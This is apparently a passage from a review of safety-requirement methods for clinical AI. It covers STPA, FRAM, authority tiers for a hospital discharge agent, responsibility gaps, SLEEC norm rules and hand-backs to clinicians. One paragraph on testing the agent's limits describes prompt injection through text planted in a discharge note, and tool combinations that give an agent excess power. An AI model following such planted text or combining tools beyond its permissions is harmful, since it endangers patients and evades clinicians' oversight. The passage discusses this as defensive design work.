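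> When a nurse starts an infusion on a verbal order, the pump shall apply the same dose limits as for a written prescription. It shall record the drug, dose, time, nurse and doctor, and shall remind the nurse every 30 minutes until the doctor has written the prescription.

The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* gives more general examples of requirements from the SAM project. Staff need to keep up their core clinical skills so that they can take over if the system fails. They need a basic understanding of AI and its limits, and training to counter over-reliance. Clinicians have to remain in charge, for instance through a manual override, and the system's alerts have to keep them informed of what it is doing without overloading them. The hospital should introduce the system gradually, starting in low-risk areas.

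Some of these requirements are easy to test. A tester can press the override in the middle of an infusion and check whether it works. "Avoid alert fatigue" is testable only with a measurable limit, such as a maximum number of alerts per patient per shift. Training requirements are harder still to test, because a hospital can show that every nurse attended a course on over-reliance without learning whether any of them would notice a wrong infusion rate.

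### Control actions: STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed STPA to deal with accidents in which every component works correctly. Its users treat safety as a problem of control, and look for instructions or actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation. They proceed in four steps:

1. Name the losses that stakeholders will not accept, the hazards that could lead to those losses, and a constraint to prevent each hazard.
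2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. Take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. This can happen if the controller fails to provide it, provides it in the wrong situation, or provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order. An action that continues over time can also stop too soon or last too long.
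4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur. The controller may decide badly, the information it receives may be wrong or missing, its instruction may not arrive, or whatever it controls may not respond as expected.

The causes found in the last step become the basis for requirements. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, applied these steps to decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). One of the department's rules copies a patient's latest weight into the field that staff use to calculate doses. This is useful on hospital wards, where doctors often forget to enter the weight. But cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy. If a patient is weighed at a routine appointment, the rule changes the dosing weight, which makes the treatment plan inaccurate until staff review it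 by hand. The rule does what its writers intended, so testing the software against its specification would not reveal the problem.

Many of the causes that Thomas and colleagues identified were organisational. Three or four people looked after about 4,000 rules. They usually learned that a rule was broken only when a clinician chose to report it, and detailed logs were kept for only 30 days. The main recommendation was to make someone responsible for each rule after its release, who would check whether it still works and whether medical guidelines have changed. A learned model needs such a person at least as much as the hand-written rules behind these alerts do, because its error rate can change without anyone editing it.

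### STPA for diagnostic AI

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses STPA to study how a clinician works with an AI system that diagnoses disease from images. It names four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, inaccurate diagnoses, and loss of the clinician's trust in the system. The last is debatable, since a clinician who stops trusting a bad system may be protecting her patients.

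They paired each of five hazards with a constraint.

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The clinician relies too heavily on the system | The clinician must not do so |
| The clinician is biased against the system's advice | The clinician must avoid this bias |
| The system's explanations are inconsistent or unclear | The system must explain its output consistently and clearly |
| Communication breaks down | Communication must be seamless and clear |
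| The clinician's understanding does not match the system's output | The two must match |

From five control actions, such as "clinician verifies the diagnosis", the researchers derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them. They condensed the results into six guidelines, which say that designers should make explanations clear, show the system's status and reliability, let clinicians ask for more explanation, encourage an appropriate level of trust, point out explanations that conflict, and keep mental workload low. A prototype screen applies the guidelines through a confidence score, an agreement score, a written summary from a language model, and prompts to think again.

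The agreement score is the only part that they tested. Explanation methods try to show what led a model to its answer, and different methods can give different explanations for the same answer. Hagiwara and colleagues ran an older image classifier, AlexNet, on 40 images of moles and melanomas. They then compared two methods that highlight the areas of an image that mattered most, using this measure:

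agreement = area that both methods highlight / area that at least one method highlights

If each method highlights 100 pixels and they share 23, the agreement is 23/177, or 0.13. The average across the 40 images was also 0.13. Two other methods, which score human-recognisable features instead of areas, agreed better. They averaged 0.70 on a different measure, cosine similarity, where 1 means that both methods give the features the same relative importance.

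The researchers treat agreement of 0.4 or below as a warning that the explanation may be unreliable. In their example, the system confidently diagnoses melanoma in an unusual mole, but the highlighted areas have an agreement of only 0.363, so the clinician takes a closer look. Yet that score is almost three times the average. The published mean and variance imply that at least four in five images scored 0.4 or below, so the warning would appear for most patients, and clinicians would have good reason to start ignoring it.

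Hagiwara and colleagues also do not report whether the model was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed, as it would need to be for the score to be useful as a warning. They acknowledge that methods can agree about a wrong diagnosis and disagree about a right one. No clinicians took part in the test, so its results cannot show whether the score would reduce over-reliance.

### "Must not rely too heavily"

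The first constraint in the analysis is that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system. This describes what everyone hopes for, but it has two serious problems as a requirement.

Nobody can verify the constraint against relying too heavily on the AI, because it does not define "too heavily" and a tester can learn little from a single decision. One doctor may study an image for two minutes and agree with the AI, while another agrees without looking, and both records will show the same diagnosis. The constraint against bias towards the clinician's own judgement adds to the problem, because together the two require clinicians to trust the system by the right amount, and clinicians have no way of knowing what that amount is for a given patient.

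It also makes the clinician responsible for a hazard that the developers help to create, because they decide whether she sees the AI's answer before forming her own view, how confident that answer looks, and how many cases the system gives her each hour. If she then accepts a wrong diagnosis, only she has broken the constraint.

Rewriting it means asking what the system could do to make over-reliance less likely, and what a tester could observe. One possible requirement concerns the order of events on the screen:

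> The system shall not show its diagnosis until the clinician has recorded a provisional diagnosis. If the two differ, the system shall not file the report until the clinician has chosen a final diagnosis and recorded a reason.

A tester can check this in a few minutes. It is not enough, though, because clinicians might enter the dummy inputs that Giebel and colleagues warn about. A further requirement should cover the result:

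> Before release, the developer shall test the system with clinicians from its intended user group, on images that include some the AI misdiagnoses. Where the AI is wrong, the clinicians' error rate with the system shall be no more than 5 percentage points higher than without it. Where the AI is right, their error rate shall be lower with the system than without it.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 60 of the test images. Clinicians misdiagnose 12 of them (20%) without the AI and 21 (35%) with it. This is an increase of 15 percentage points, so the system fails and the developers have to change it. The last sentence of the requirement addresses the opposite problem, in which clinicians ignore good advice and so do no better with the system than without it.

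The 5-point limit is only an example, and clinicians and patients should help set the real one. Clinicians may be more careful in a test than at the end of a long shift, so a hospital would still need to monitor for over-reliance after release. But the requirement now has a definite result, and the developers are responsible for meeting it.

### A worked example: reconciling medicines at discharge

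In this hypothetical example, an agent compares a patient's medicines lists before she goes home. The loss to prevent is injury from her medicines, and the hazard is that she leaves hospital with a wrong or incomplete list, or without one.

If analysts draw the original tool's three sources as arrows in the control structure, they can already see that no information comes from the patient, which is why the tool missed the ibuprofen she bought at a supermarket. In this version, a nurse therefore also asks her what she takes and enters the answer in the record.

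The control action is "hold the discharge summary in draft". Holding goes on over time, so it can be unsafe in all four ways.

| How it is unsafe | Situation | Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not hold the summary | The patient takes ibuprofen, which is missing from the discharge list | The nurse typed "ibuprofen" as free text, and the agent compares only coded entries | The agent shall treat every free-text medicine as an unresolved difference until a clinician has recorded a decision on it |
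| The agent holds the summary when it should not | The patient needs an urgent transfer, and the receiving doctors get no medicines list | The agent has no information about urgency | When a clinician marks a transfer as urgent, the agent shall release the summary, label it "medicines not reconciled" and list the open differences |
| The agent holds the summary too late | The ward has already sent it | The doctor starts the discharge only when the patient is ready to leave, and staff send the summary before the comparison finishes | The agent shall hold every summary from the moment of its creation, before it compares any records |
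| The agent stops holding the summary too soon | The summary goes out with a dose still in question | A pharmacy technician has found a difference but has not yet reached the nurse, and the agent treats the technician's finished check as approval | The agent shall release a non-urgent summary only when a clinician has recorded a decision on every difference |

Three of the causes have a basis in real hospitals. Thomas and colleagues describe how a medicine entered as free text may fail to trigger an alert. The other two, the late start and the slow contact between pharmacy and ward, come from *Enhancing team process improvement* (van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner, 2026), a FRAM study of medication reconciliation on nine Dutch hospital wards. The researchers interviewed 63 nurses, doctors and pharmacy technicians and compared each ward's protocol with its practice. The actual process had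 more activities, involved more people and was less linear than the protocols described. An analyst who had read only the protocols could easily have missed the late start and the slow contact.

Each requirement can also be tested. To test for the late hold, a tester creates a summary and immediately tries to send it. To test for the early release, the tester completes the pharmacy check, leaves one difference unresolved, and sees whether the summary stays in draft.

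New requirements can introduce new hazards, so the analysts have to ask their questions again. On one of the Dutch wards, the way staff reconciled medicines varied at weekends. If no clinician is free on Saturday to decide about an open difference, the agent will keep holding the summary and the patient may go home without a list. This is an example of the fourth way, because the hold lasts too long. An engineer could require the agent to alert the doctor on duty if any difference is still open two hours before the planned departure. A doctor in a hurry might then dismiss all the differences unread, so the analysts should treat "clinician records a decision" as another control action and ask when it would be unsafe.

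### What the methods find and miss

Guidewords are good at exposing missing, late or wrong data, and a small team can apply them to a single interface. They are less useful for explaining why staff would work around the system. FRAM is better for that, but it describes the work before the AI is introduced, and the AI will change that work. STPA connects people, software and management, but it produces long lists of scenarios. For a discharge agent, it would be sensible to study the ward with FRAM, use what staff say to find causes in an STPA, and then apply guidewords to the data connections.

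In all three methods, the results depend heavily on what the analysts choose to include. Thomas and colleagues identified the staffing of the VA's IT team as a problem because they had included the team in their control structure. Hagiwara and colleagues concentrated on the clinician and the diagnostic system and set aside data quality and algorithm failures. With that scope, even a careful analysis is unlikely to find an understaffed maintenance team or a gap in the training data.

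The two teams also differ in how complete they consider their lists. Thomas and colleagues state that theirs are not exhaustive. Hagiwara and colleagues concede that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, but write that their scenarios cover the full space of relevant failures between clinician and AI. Their study does not establish that coverage. A second team could test it by repeating the analysis without seeing the first list.

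A FRAM analysis depends heavily on which staff the analysts ask. *From FRAM Guidelines to Reality* reports that people in the same process describe different functions, and that no guidance exists on how to handle the differences. Van Dijk and colleagues relied on interviews because the COVID-19 pandemic prevented them from observing the wards. Eight of their nine wards proposed or made improvements, but the researchers could not check whether these lasted and did not measure effects on patients. They also report that FRAM diagrams can overwhelm people new to the method.

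Hazard analysis also takes skilled people. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* applied STPA to a radiotherapy machine that adjusts to a patient's movements. Four medical physicists led the analysis, working with a hospital team made up mainly of two more physicists and two radiation therapists. A small hospital buying a discharge agent is unlikely to have such a group, so it will probably depend on the developer's analysis.

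There is little direct evidence on which method works best. Stefanakos and colleagues used both SHARD and STPA on MammoBot, but for different purposes, so their results cannot show which would have found more hazards. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* concludes that analysts have to adapt STPA to each task and should expect to assess more variables than with traditional methods. Hagiwara and colleagues rate STPA above HAZOP and SHARD for its treatment of people working with AI, but this is their own judgement, given in support of their choice of method. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would give separate teams the same clinical AI system and a different method each, then check their lists against the incidents that occurred once hospitals were using it.

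## Proposals for specifying what an AI agent may do

A hazard analysis of an agent starts from a list of its control actions, so somebody must have decided what the agent may do. Arora and colleagues argue that teams often bury this decision in the prompt (the written instructions to a language model), in the definitions of the software tools the agent can call, and in the policies that govern the agent while it runs. Clinicians are unlikely to read any of these. Arora and colleagues want teams to treat the decision as a requirement and record it in two documents. The Agency Justification Record explains why a task needs an agent, and the Agentic Delegation Policy sets out what the agent may do and when it must give control back to a person.

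One related proposal identifies situations in which nobody can properly answer for what an AI system does. Another turns social and legal norms into rules that software can check.

### Whether to build an agent at all

The Agency Justification Record has six criteria, and a task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of them. Arora and colleagues apply them to discharge coordination and, for contrast, to an agent that comments on programmers' code changes.

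| Criterion | Discharge agent | Code review agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fix the steps or their order in advance | Met: the work crosses several systems and is full of exceptions | Not met: the checks are largely predictable |
| The task depends on unstructured information | Met: clinical notes, insurers' letters, ambiguous histories | Not met: the rules are explicit |
| The task involves acting across systems | Met: health records and insurers' systems | Not met: it only reads code changes |
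| People can check progress | Met: reconciliation status, completeness, sign-off | Met: accuracy of the comments |
| The team can limit the harm | Met: nothing is final until a clinician signs off | Met: a developer checks each comment first |
| The agent should beat simpler methods by a stated margin | Met: at least 20% less delay and fewer medication reconciliation errors, over 90 patients | Not met: little expected gain |

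The safety-critical agent passes and the harmless code review agent fails because four of the six criteria concern whether the task needs an agent. Code review does not need one, since a language model with a fixed prompt can do it. On the last criterion, "met" means only that the team has committed to a target, because nobody can measure the benefit before the agent exists.

The team also rejects an agent, however many criteria the task meets, if a fixed workflow already performs adequately, if nobody can verify the outcomes, if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or if designers want several agents only because the design looks neat. It keeps the rejected record on file so that its successors can see why it chose something simpler.

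### The delegation policy for discharge

If the record justifies using an agent, the team writes the delegation policy. The central part of the policy sorts the agent's actions into three authority tiers. Arora and colleagues assign discharge actions to these tiers as follows.

| Authority tier | Actions |
|---|---|
| Autonomous: the agent may act alone | Read the patient's chart, compare medication lists, retrieve scheduling information |
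| Advisory: the agent may only propose | Flag differences between medication lists, draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| Prohibited: the agent may never act | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders |

The other five parts cover the conditions under which the agent works.

| Part of the policy | What it specifies for discharge |
|---|---|
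| Purpose | The agent succeeds when staff have resolved every medication difference or it has escalated them, the discharge is complete and a clinician has signed off. It stops if chart data are still missing after two hours, if a system is unavailable or if a clinician overrides it |
| Information | The agent keeps the chart and notes during the episode of care and deletes them when it closes. It may keep anonymised patterns afterwards |
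| Coordination | If its component agents disagree, the system escalates the conflict to a clinician after N attempts. If it exceeds the time limit, it passes the case to the clinician on call |
| Assurance | The system logs every access to patient data and the evidence behind every escalation. Testers try to make it break its limits |
| Evolution | After a change of model, the team repeats every test of the tiers and of escalation, and obtains clinical sign-off |

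The stop conditions prevent an agent from retrying a failed step indefinitely. Without them, an agent that cannot open the pharmacy record might keep trying all night, and the ward would not learn of the problem until the patient was ready to leave.

Some entries still need work before anyone could test them. "N attempts" has no number, and the policy does not say when the two hours begin. An engineer might write:

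> When the agent cannot obtain information it needs for a discharge, it shall retry for no more than two hours from the first failed attempt. It shall then stop work on that discharge and transfer it to the clinician on call, naming the missing information.

A tester can disconnect the pharmacy record and check that the transfer arrives in time and identifies the right source. Working out what else the clinician needs to take over is a separate design problem.

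The information and assurance parts could also conflict. Suppose the woman with pneumonia bleeds a week after going home. Investigators would want to know which medicines lists the agent compared and what it found, but the agent had deleted its working notes when she left. The log would show that the agent opened the pharmacy record, though perhaps not what the record contained that day. The policy therefore needs a rule on what investigators can still see, and for how long.

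The tests of the agent's limits include prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a discharge note and the model follows it as an instruction. They also include combinations of tools that together give the agent more power than it should have. A prohibition that exists only in the prompt is vulnerable to both. It would be safer not to give the agent any login that can sign an order. Arora and colleagues note that existing software can encode lists of permitted tools and approval steps, but that methods for turning the rest of the policy into working controls do not yet exist.

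### Does prohibiting the dangerous actions solve the problem?

High-stakes or irreversible actions are grounds for rejection, yet hospital discharge passes even though it involves several. The most natural explanation is that the rule covers only actions the agent itself could take, and the prohibited tier removes the worst of these.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, argue for a similar idea for agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. They assess what an agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do, much as an employee who can approve a payment may still need a manager's signature. If the risk is unacceptable at one level of permission, the company moves the agent down a level. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the company does not deploy the agent.

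This makes the two parts of Arora and colleagues' proposal consistent, but it does not remove the danger. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent limited to advice can still make people's decisions worse. Comparing medication lists is in the autonomous tier because it does not change the record. But if the agent overlooks a tenfold difference in dose, a clinician may sign a discharge order with the wrong dose. Barring the agent from signing orders helps only if the clinician notices the error, and experiments on automation bias test how often clinicians do.

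The tiers are also incomplete. One of the component agents works with insurers' portals and outpatient booking systems, but the tiers mention only retrieving scheduling information. They do not say whether it may submit an application to an insurer or book an appointment. These actions are hard to classify, because staff can cancel a wrong booking but cannot always recover the place that another patient needed. Zheng and colleagues would allow a supervised agent to take such a step if a person approves it, if staff can reverse it or if there is some way to limit the damage. For home nursing, an engineer could make the step easier to reverse:

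> The agent may reserve a home-nursing place for up to 24 hours. It shall not confirm the reservation until the discharge planner has approved it. If the planner has not approved it within that time, the agent shall release the place.

The policy should also state that the agent may not take any unlisted action. Otherwise, whoever configures the software will decide which of those actions to allow.

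But each new prohibition weakens the case for an agent. If the team also forbids bookings and applications, the system will only read, compare and draft. It will hardly meet the criterion about acting across systems, and a fixed workflow with a language model for drafting might serve just as well. A team should therefore return to the Agency Justification Record after filling in the tiers and check whether the remaining tasks still need an agent.

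### What 90 patients can show

The main purpose of the target, a 20% reduction over 90 patient episodes, is to make it possible to show that the team is wrong. Whether 90 episodes are enough depends on how common the errors are.

Assume that 30% of discharges currently contain at least one medication reconciliation error, and that a large audit has established this precisely. The figure is an assumption for the sake of the calculation. Among 90 patients, the hospital would expect 27 faulty discharges. A 20% relative reduction would lower the rate to 24%, or about 22 faulty discharges. The number would vary by chance even if nothing changed, with a standard deviation of

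√(90 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 4.3

The expected improvement of 5.4 discharges is therefore not much larger than the ordinary variation between one group of 90 patients and the next.

If the team applied the target literally, the agent would pass with 21 or fewer faulty discharges. An agent that really had reduced the rate to 24% would pass only about half the time, and one that made no difference would pass about one time in ten. A conventional statistical test, with at most a 5% chance of approving an agent that made no difference, would lower the limit to 19. The agent with the 24% rate would then pass only about 30% of the time.

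To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the hospital would need about 350 patients. If it also had to measure the baseline, it would need about 680 patients with the agent and 680 without. If the baseline were 10% instead of 30%, the hospital would need about 1,300 patients even if it already knew the baseline. Delay is measured in hours, so its sample size needs a separate calculation based on how much delay varies between patients.

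Rare harms are even harder to detect. If none of the 90 patients suffered a serious injury, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. A hospital could reasonably use 90 episodes to find practical problems, but it should not treat them as proof of benefit or safety.

Nobody has run even this trial, and only one of the two practitioners whom Arora and colleagues consulted had a background in healthcare.

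### From responsibility gaps to oversight requirements

The advisory tier requires a person's approval but does not ensure that the person is in a position to give it. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) focus on finding these responsibility gaps, cases where no person can fairly be held responsible for what an AI system has done, perhaps because the person in charge could not understand its output or had no power to change it.

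Their method has four steps:

1. Describe the system pattern, according to how often people can intervene and how much of the system's reasoning they can see.
2. Describe each human role, according to the person's authority and what she does with the system. The five common roles are operator, reviewer, coordinator, maintainer and auditor.
3. Look up the combination of pattern and role in a table that names 20 typical gaps.
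4. Write requirements that close the gap.

In one of their hospital scenarios, the system writes medication instructions and reminders for each patient after discharge and sends them without anyone reading them first. Doctors and nurses occasionally review a sample. A clinical oversight coordinator receives reports on how many messages went out and what patients thought of them.

People seldom intervene in this system, and nothing in the scenario suggests that they can see how it composes a message. Mao and colleagues call this pattern "autonomous generation". For a coordinator, their table gives an ownership gap, in which several people share responsibility but none clearly accepts it. Suppose a message tells the woman with pneumonia to take her blood thinner twice a day instead of once. The coordinator's report counts the message as delivered, and the patient may even rate it as helpful.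 An engineer might close the gap like this:

> The system shall not send a message that contains medication instructions until a named clinician has checked it against the patient's discharge plan and approved it. Each week, the coordinator shall compare 50 sent messages with the corresponding plans and report every difference.

Arora and colleagues prohibit an agent from sending instructions to the patient. The gap table does not show whether an agent should have this power, but it helps a team check that whoever supervises the agent has enough information and authority to oversee it. The two methods could therefore work well together.

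Mao and colleagues tested their method with 24 people. Seventeen were computer science students, and the rest were software engineers, quantitative analysts and early-career researchers. Each participant wrote requirements for two hospital scenarios. They used an ordinary goal-based method for one scenario and added the gap analysis to that method for the other. Two experts scored the requirements from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

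| Quality | Ordinary method | With gap analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Clear links between gaps, roles and requirements | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Traceable reasoning from step to step | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The gap analysis made the requirements more orderly but hardly more complete, a disappointing result for a method meant to reveal missing oversight. It took about a minute and a half longer on average. Participants were more enthusiastic, giving it 4.33 out of 5 for overall effectiveness, but the statement they rated was that the second approach was better than the first. According to the published procedure, everyone used the ordinary method first, so practice may have improved the second set of requirements. The study did not test whether the requirements would have prevented any harm.

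### Rules with exceptions

Neither authority tiers nor responsibility gaps settle what an agent should do when a patient refuses help or two duties collide. Researchers in York, Toronto and elsewhere have developed a language for such cases, known as SLEEC because it covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Its rules have this form:

> when [something happens] then [take this action] within [time limit] unless [condition] then [take another action]

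*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process for building such norms into an AI agent. Developers list what the agent can detect and do. Stakeholders such as lawyers, ethicists and users write rules about those capabilities, and software checks the rules for faults. The developers then build the rules into the agent and verify that its design obeys them.

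Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule requires it to call emergency support within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user does not agree. An unconscious user cannot agree, so the robot would not call for help. The researchers repair the rule by applying the exception only when the user is responsive. The robot then needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive, for instance by asking whether the user is okay and recognising an answer.

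When a rule has several exceptions, their order can change what the agent does. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives nine rules for a robot that assists diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, when a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If she did too few repetitions, it encourages her instead. If it has already encouraged her, it asks how she is. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Later exceptions override earlier ones, so when all three apply, the robot alerts the nurse. If the order were reversed, it would encourage her to continue despite the physical problem.

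De Sanctis and colleagues put the rules in a separate program that monitors the robot and corrects its behaviour. The program enforced the rules in simulation and on a real robot, with negligible delay. Because the rules are separate, developers can change one without rebuilding the robot.

### How tools find conflicts

People from different professions can easily write rules that are sensible on their own but fail in combination. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), Feng, Townsend and colleagues translate the rules into logic and use a program to search for sequences of events that expose a fault. The program looks for five kinds of fault, illustrated here with discharge examples.

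| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict: triggering the rule always breaks some rule | At discharge, one rule requires a summary for the family doctor and another forbids it |
| Situational conflict: the rules clash only in some circumstances | The clash occurs only if the patient withdraws consent that day |
| Redundancy: other rules already cover this one | One rule requires the summary within two hours and another within 24 |
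| Insufficiency: the agent can obey every rule and still do harm | A relative learns the diagnosis without the patient's consent |
| Over-restriction: the rules block the system's purpose | The agent may never contact the nursing service it has to book |

Situational conflicts are the hardest to spot by reading. The discharge staff in the German study wanted software to update families automatically, although one relative on file turned out to be an ex-partner. A discharge planner and a lawyer might propose these two rules:

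> Rule 1: when DischargeConfirmed then NotifyRelative within 60 minutes
>
> Rule 2: when ConsentWithdrawn then not NotifyRelative within 24 hours

Suppose the patient withdraws her consent at 13:30 and the doctor confirms her discharge at 14:00. Rule 1 requires a message by 15:00, but Rule 2 forbids one until 13:30 the next day. The ban covers the whole period in which the agent is supposed to send the message, so the agent must break one of the rules. The checking program searches for this pattern.

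The obvious repair is to add an exception to Rule 1:

> Rule 1, first repair: when DischargeConfirmed then NotifyRelative within 60 minutes unless (not relativeConsent) then AlertPlanner within 15 minutes

This deals with a withdrawal at 13:30. But suppose the patient still consents at 14:00 and changes her mind at 14:10, before the agent has sent anything. The agent checked her consent when the doctor confirmed the discharge, so it still has to send the message by 15:00, but Rule 2 now forbids sending it. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in a design for wearable medical sensors, where a patient restricts her consent while outdoor monitoring is under way.

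The language also has the word "otherwise", for an action that does not happen in time:

> Rule 1, second repair: when DischargeConfirmed then NotifyRelative within 60 minutes otherwise AlertPlanner within 15 minutes, unless (not relativeConsent) then AlertPlanner within 15 minutes

If the patient withdraws consent at 14:10, the agent sends her relative no message, and the planner receives an alert by 15:15. The planner can then ask the patient who else could be at home when she arrives. A tester can withdraw consent for one invented patient at 13:30 and for another at 14:10, and check that in both cases the planner receives an alert and the relative receives no message.

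The rules no longer conflict, but Rule 2 still expires after 24 hours, and then nothing forbids the agent from writing to the relative. The program would report this as an insufficiency only if someone had listed "relative told without consent" among the outcomes to avoid.

A program also cannot determine which repair is right. The home robot must also call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but when a person on the floor refuses, another rule bans calls for four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening that ban to one minute. This makes the rules consistent, but a conscious person's refusal then counts for only one minute, even if there is no fire. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would respect the refusal for the full four minutes when no alarm sounds.

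### What happened when people wrote the rules

Feng and colleagues report 62 faults in 233 rules across nine case studies. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports only 40 faults in the same number of rules, for what appears to be the same exercise. On either count, faults were common in rules that professionals had written carefully.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of how people arrive at such rules. In it, two pairs of people, a philosopher with a psychologist and a lawyer with a doctor, wrote rules for a phone app that monitors chronic lung disease and for a robot that helps people with dementia.

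| Method | Pair | System | Rules | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Philosopher and psychologist | Lung disease app | 19 | None found |
| Guidance on covering every capability | Lawyer and doctor | Dementia robot | 57 | 24 conflicts, 12 redundancies |
| Guidance and checking tool | Lawyer and doctor | Lung disease app | 28 | None |
| Guidance and checking tool | Philosopher and psychologist | Dementia robot | 26 | None |

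The first pair, which had no guidance, avoided conflicts partly by writing few rules about few of the app's functions. The pair with guidance but no tool wrote far more rules than it could check by hand. The pairs with the tool removed every fault in about three rounds on average, but took at least twice as long as the pair with only guidance.

The results fit the view that thorough elicitation creates conflicts that people need software to find. They are weak evidence, however, because there were only two pairs, all four people co-authored the paper, and the conditions differed in both people and systems. The checked rule set for the robot was also less than half the size of the unchecked one and covered fewer events. It was consistent, but the study cannot show whether it protected patients better.

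The checking program also misses some conflicts because it treats every name in a rule as unrelated to the others. If the lawyer had written "not ShareHealthInformation" in Rule 2, the program would have found no conflict with "NotifyRelative". Feng and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4, to suggest connections between names for the nine earlier case studies. The human reviewers accepted 53 of its 103 suggestions, and these 53 exposed 13 new faults, including six rules that could never apply without a breach. Newer models may well be more accurate, but someone who knows the work would still have to review their suggestions.

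People also need to understand what the program reports. An early version listed the value of every measurement at every moment. When Kolyakov and colleagues removed most of the irrelevant values, all four people who tried both versions resolved problems faster with the new one, though they worked on different cases with each version. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) used a language model to explain the conflicts in plain language. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each resolved all four faults in a rule set with its help, but only two of four in 25 minutes without it. Both groups used the language model first, so practice cannot explain the better result, but they may have been more tired when they worked without it.

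### Common ground and missing evidence

Authority tiers, gap tables and SLEEC rules all put in writing decisions that developers might otherwise make alone, so that a nurse, lawyer or patient can challenge them before the agent is used on a ward. Two of the proposals also allow for the conclusion that nobody should build the agent. Arora and colleagues include grounds for rejection, and Calinescu and colleagues describe cancelling a project that cannot satisfy its rules as a positive outcome.

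No study has used any of the three methods to specify a discharge agent that then worked with real patients, so it is unknown whether such an agent would make fewer mistakes than one whose developers wrote a careful prompt. A useful first experiment would be to give several teams the same discharge task, have some of them use these methods, and test all the resulting agents on the same difficult cases.

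Those cases should include messy records. The home robot can learn from a sensor that a smoke alarm has gone off, but a discharge agent may have to work out from a nurse's note, such as "prefers we ring her son now, not Peter", whether a patient consents to sharing her medical details. If it misreads the note, it can obey every rule and still send them to Peter.

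## Prototypes that hand tasks back to clinicians

When an agent cannot determine from a nurse's note whether a patient consents, a person has to decide. Arora and colleagues' policy lists the conditions under which a discharge agent stops work, but someone still has to learn that it has stopped, understand the case and take it over.

### A bare alert and a complete hand-back

Suppose the woman with pneumonia is due to leave hospital at 14:00 on Thursday. Her family doctor's records list her blood thinner, apixaban, at 5 mg twice a day, but the ward chart lists it at 2.5 mg. Too little could let a clot form, and too much could make her bleed. The agent is not allowed to choose between the two doses, so her discharge stalls.

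A bare alert might put "Medication discrepancy: apixaban. Please review" in the ward's shared inbox. Because anyone on the ward could deal with it, each person may assume that a colleague has. Whoever opens it has to look up both lists and find out who changed the dose, and may not realise that the patient leaves in three hours. The agent cannot detect whether anyone has taken over.

A complete hand-back fixes six things.

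| Part | Question it settles | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When must the agent return the task? | The doses still differ three hours before she is due to leave |
| Named recipient | Who takes it? | The doctor responsible for her discharge, then the doctor on duty |
| Information | What does that person need to continue? | Both doses with their sources and dates, her latest kidney result, what the agent has done, what remains, and the deadline |
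| Confirmation | What counts as taking over? | The doctor accepts the task. Opening the message is not enough |
| Time limit | How long does the agent wait? | 30 minutes for each doctor |
| Safe state | What happens if nobody responds? | The summary stays in draft, the agent changes no medicine, and the nurse in charge learns that the discharge is on hold |

A tester can open the message without accepting the task, wait 30 minutes and see whether the doctor on duty receives it.

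A clinician may accept a task without finishing it, so the hospital also needs a time limit for the decision. The safe state is only temporary. If the patient's daughter arrives at 14:00 to drive her home and nobody has decided, the patient may leave without a medicines list. The hospital therefore has to name someone senior who steps in if the doctor on duty hasn't decided in time.

### What handovers between clinicians can teach

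Clinicians hand patients over to one another at every change of shift, and researchers have studied these handovers for much longer than hand-backs from software. I-PASS, one handover method, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and contingency planning (what might go wrong, and what to do then), and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

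*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compares error rates before and after trainee doctors in nine hospitals adopted I-PASS. The study covered 10,740 admissions, all in children's medicine.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |

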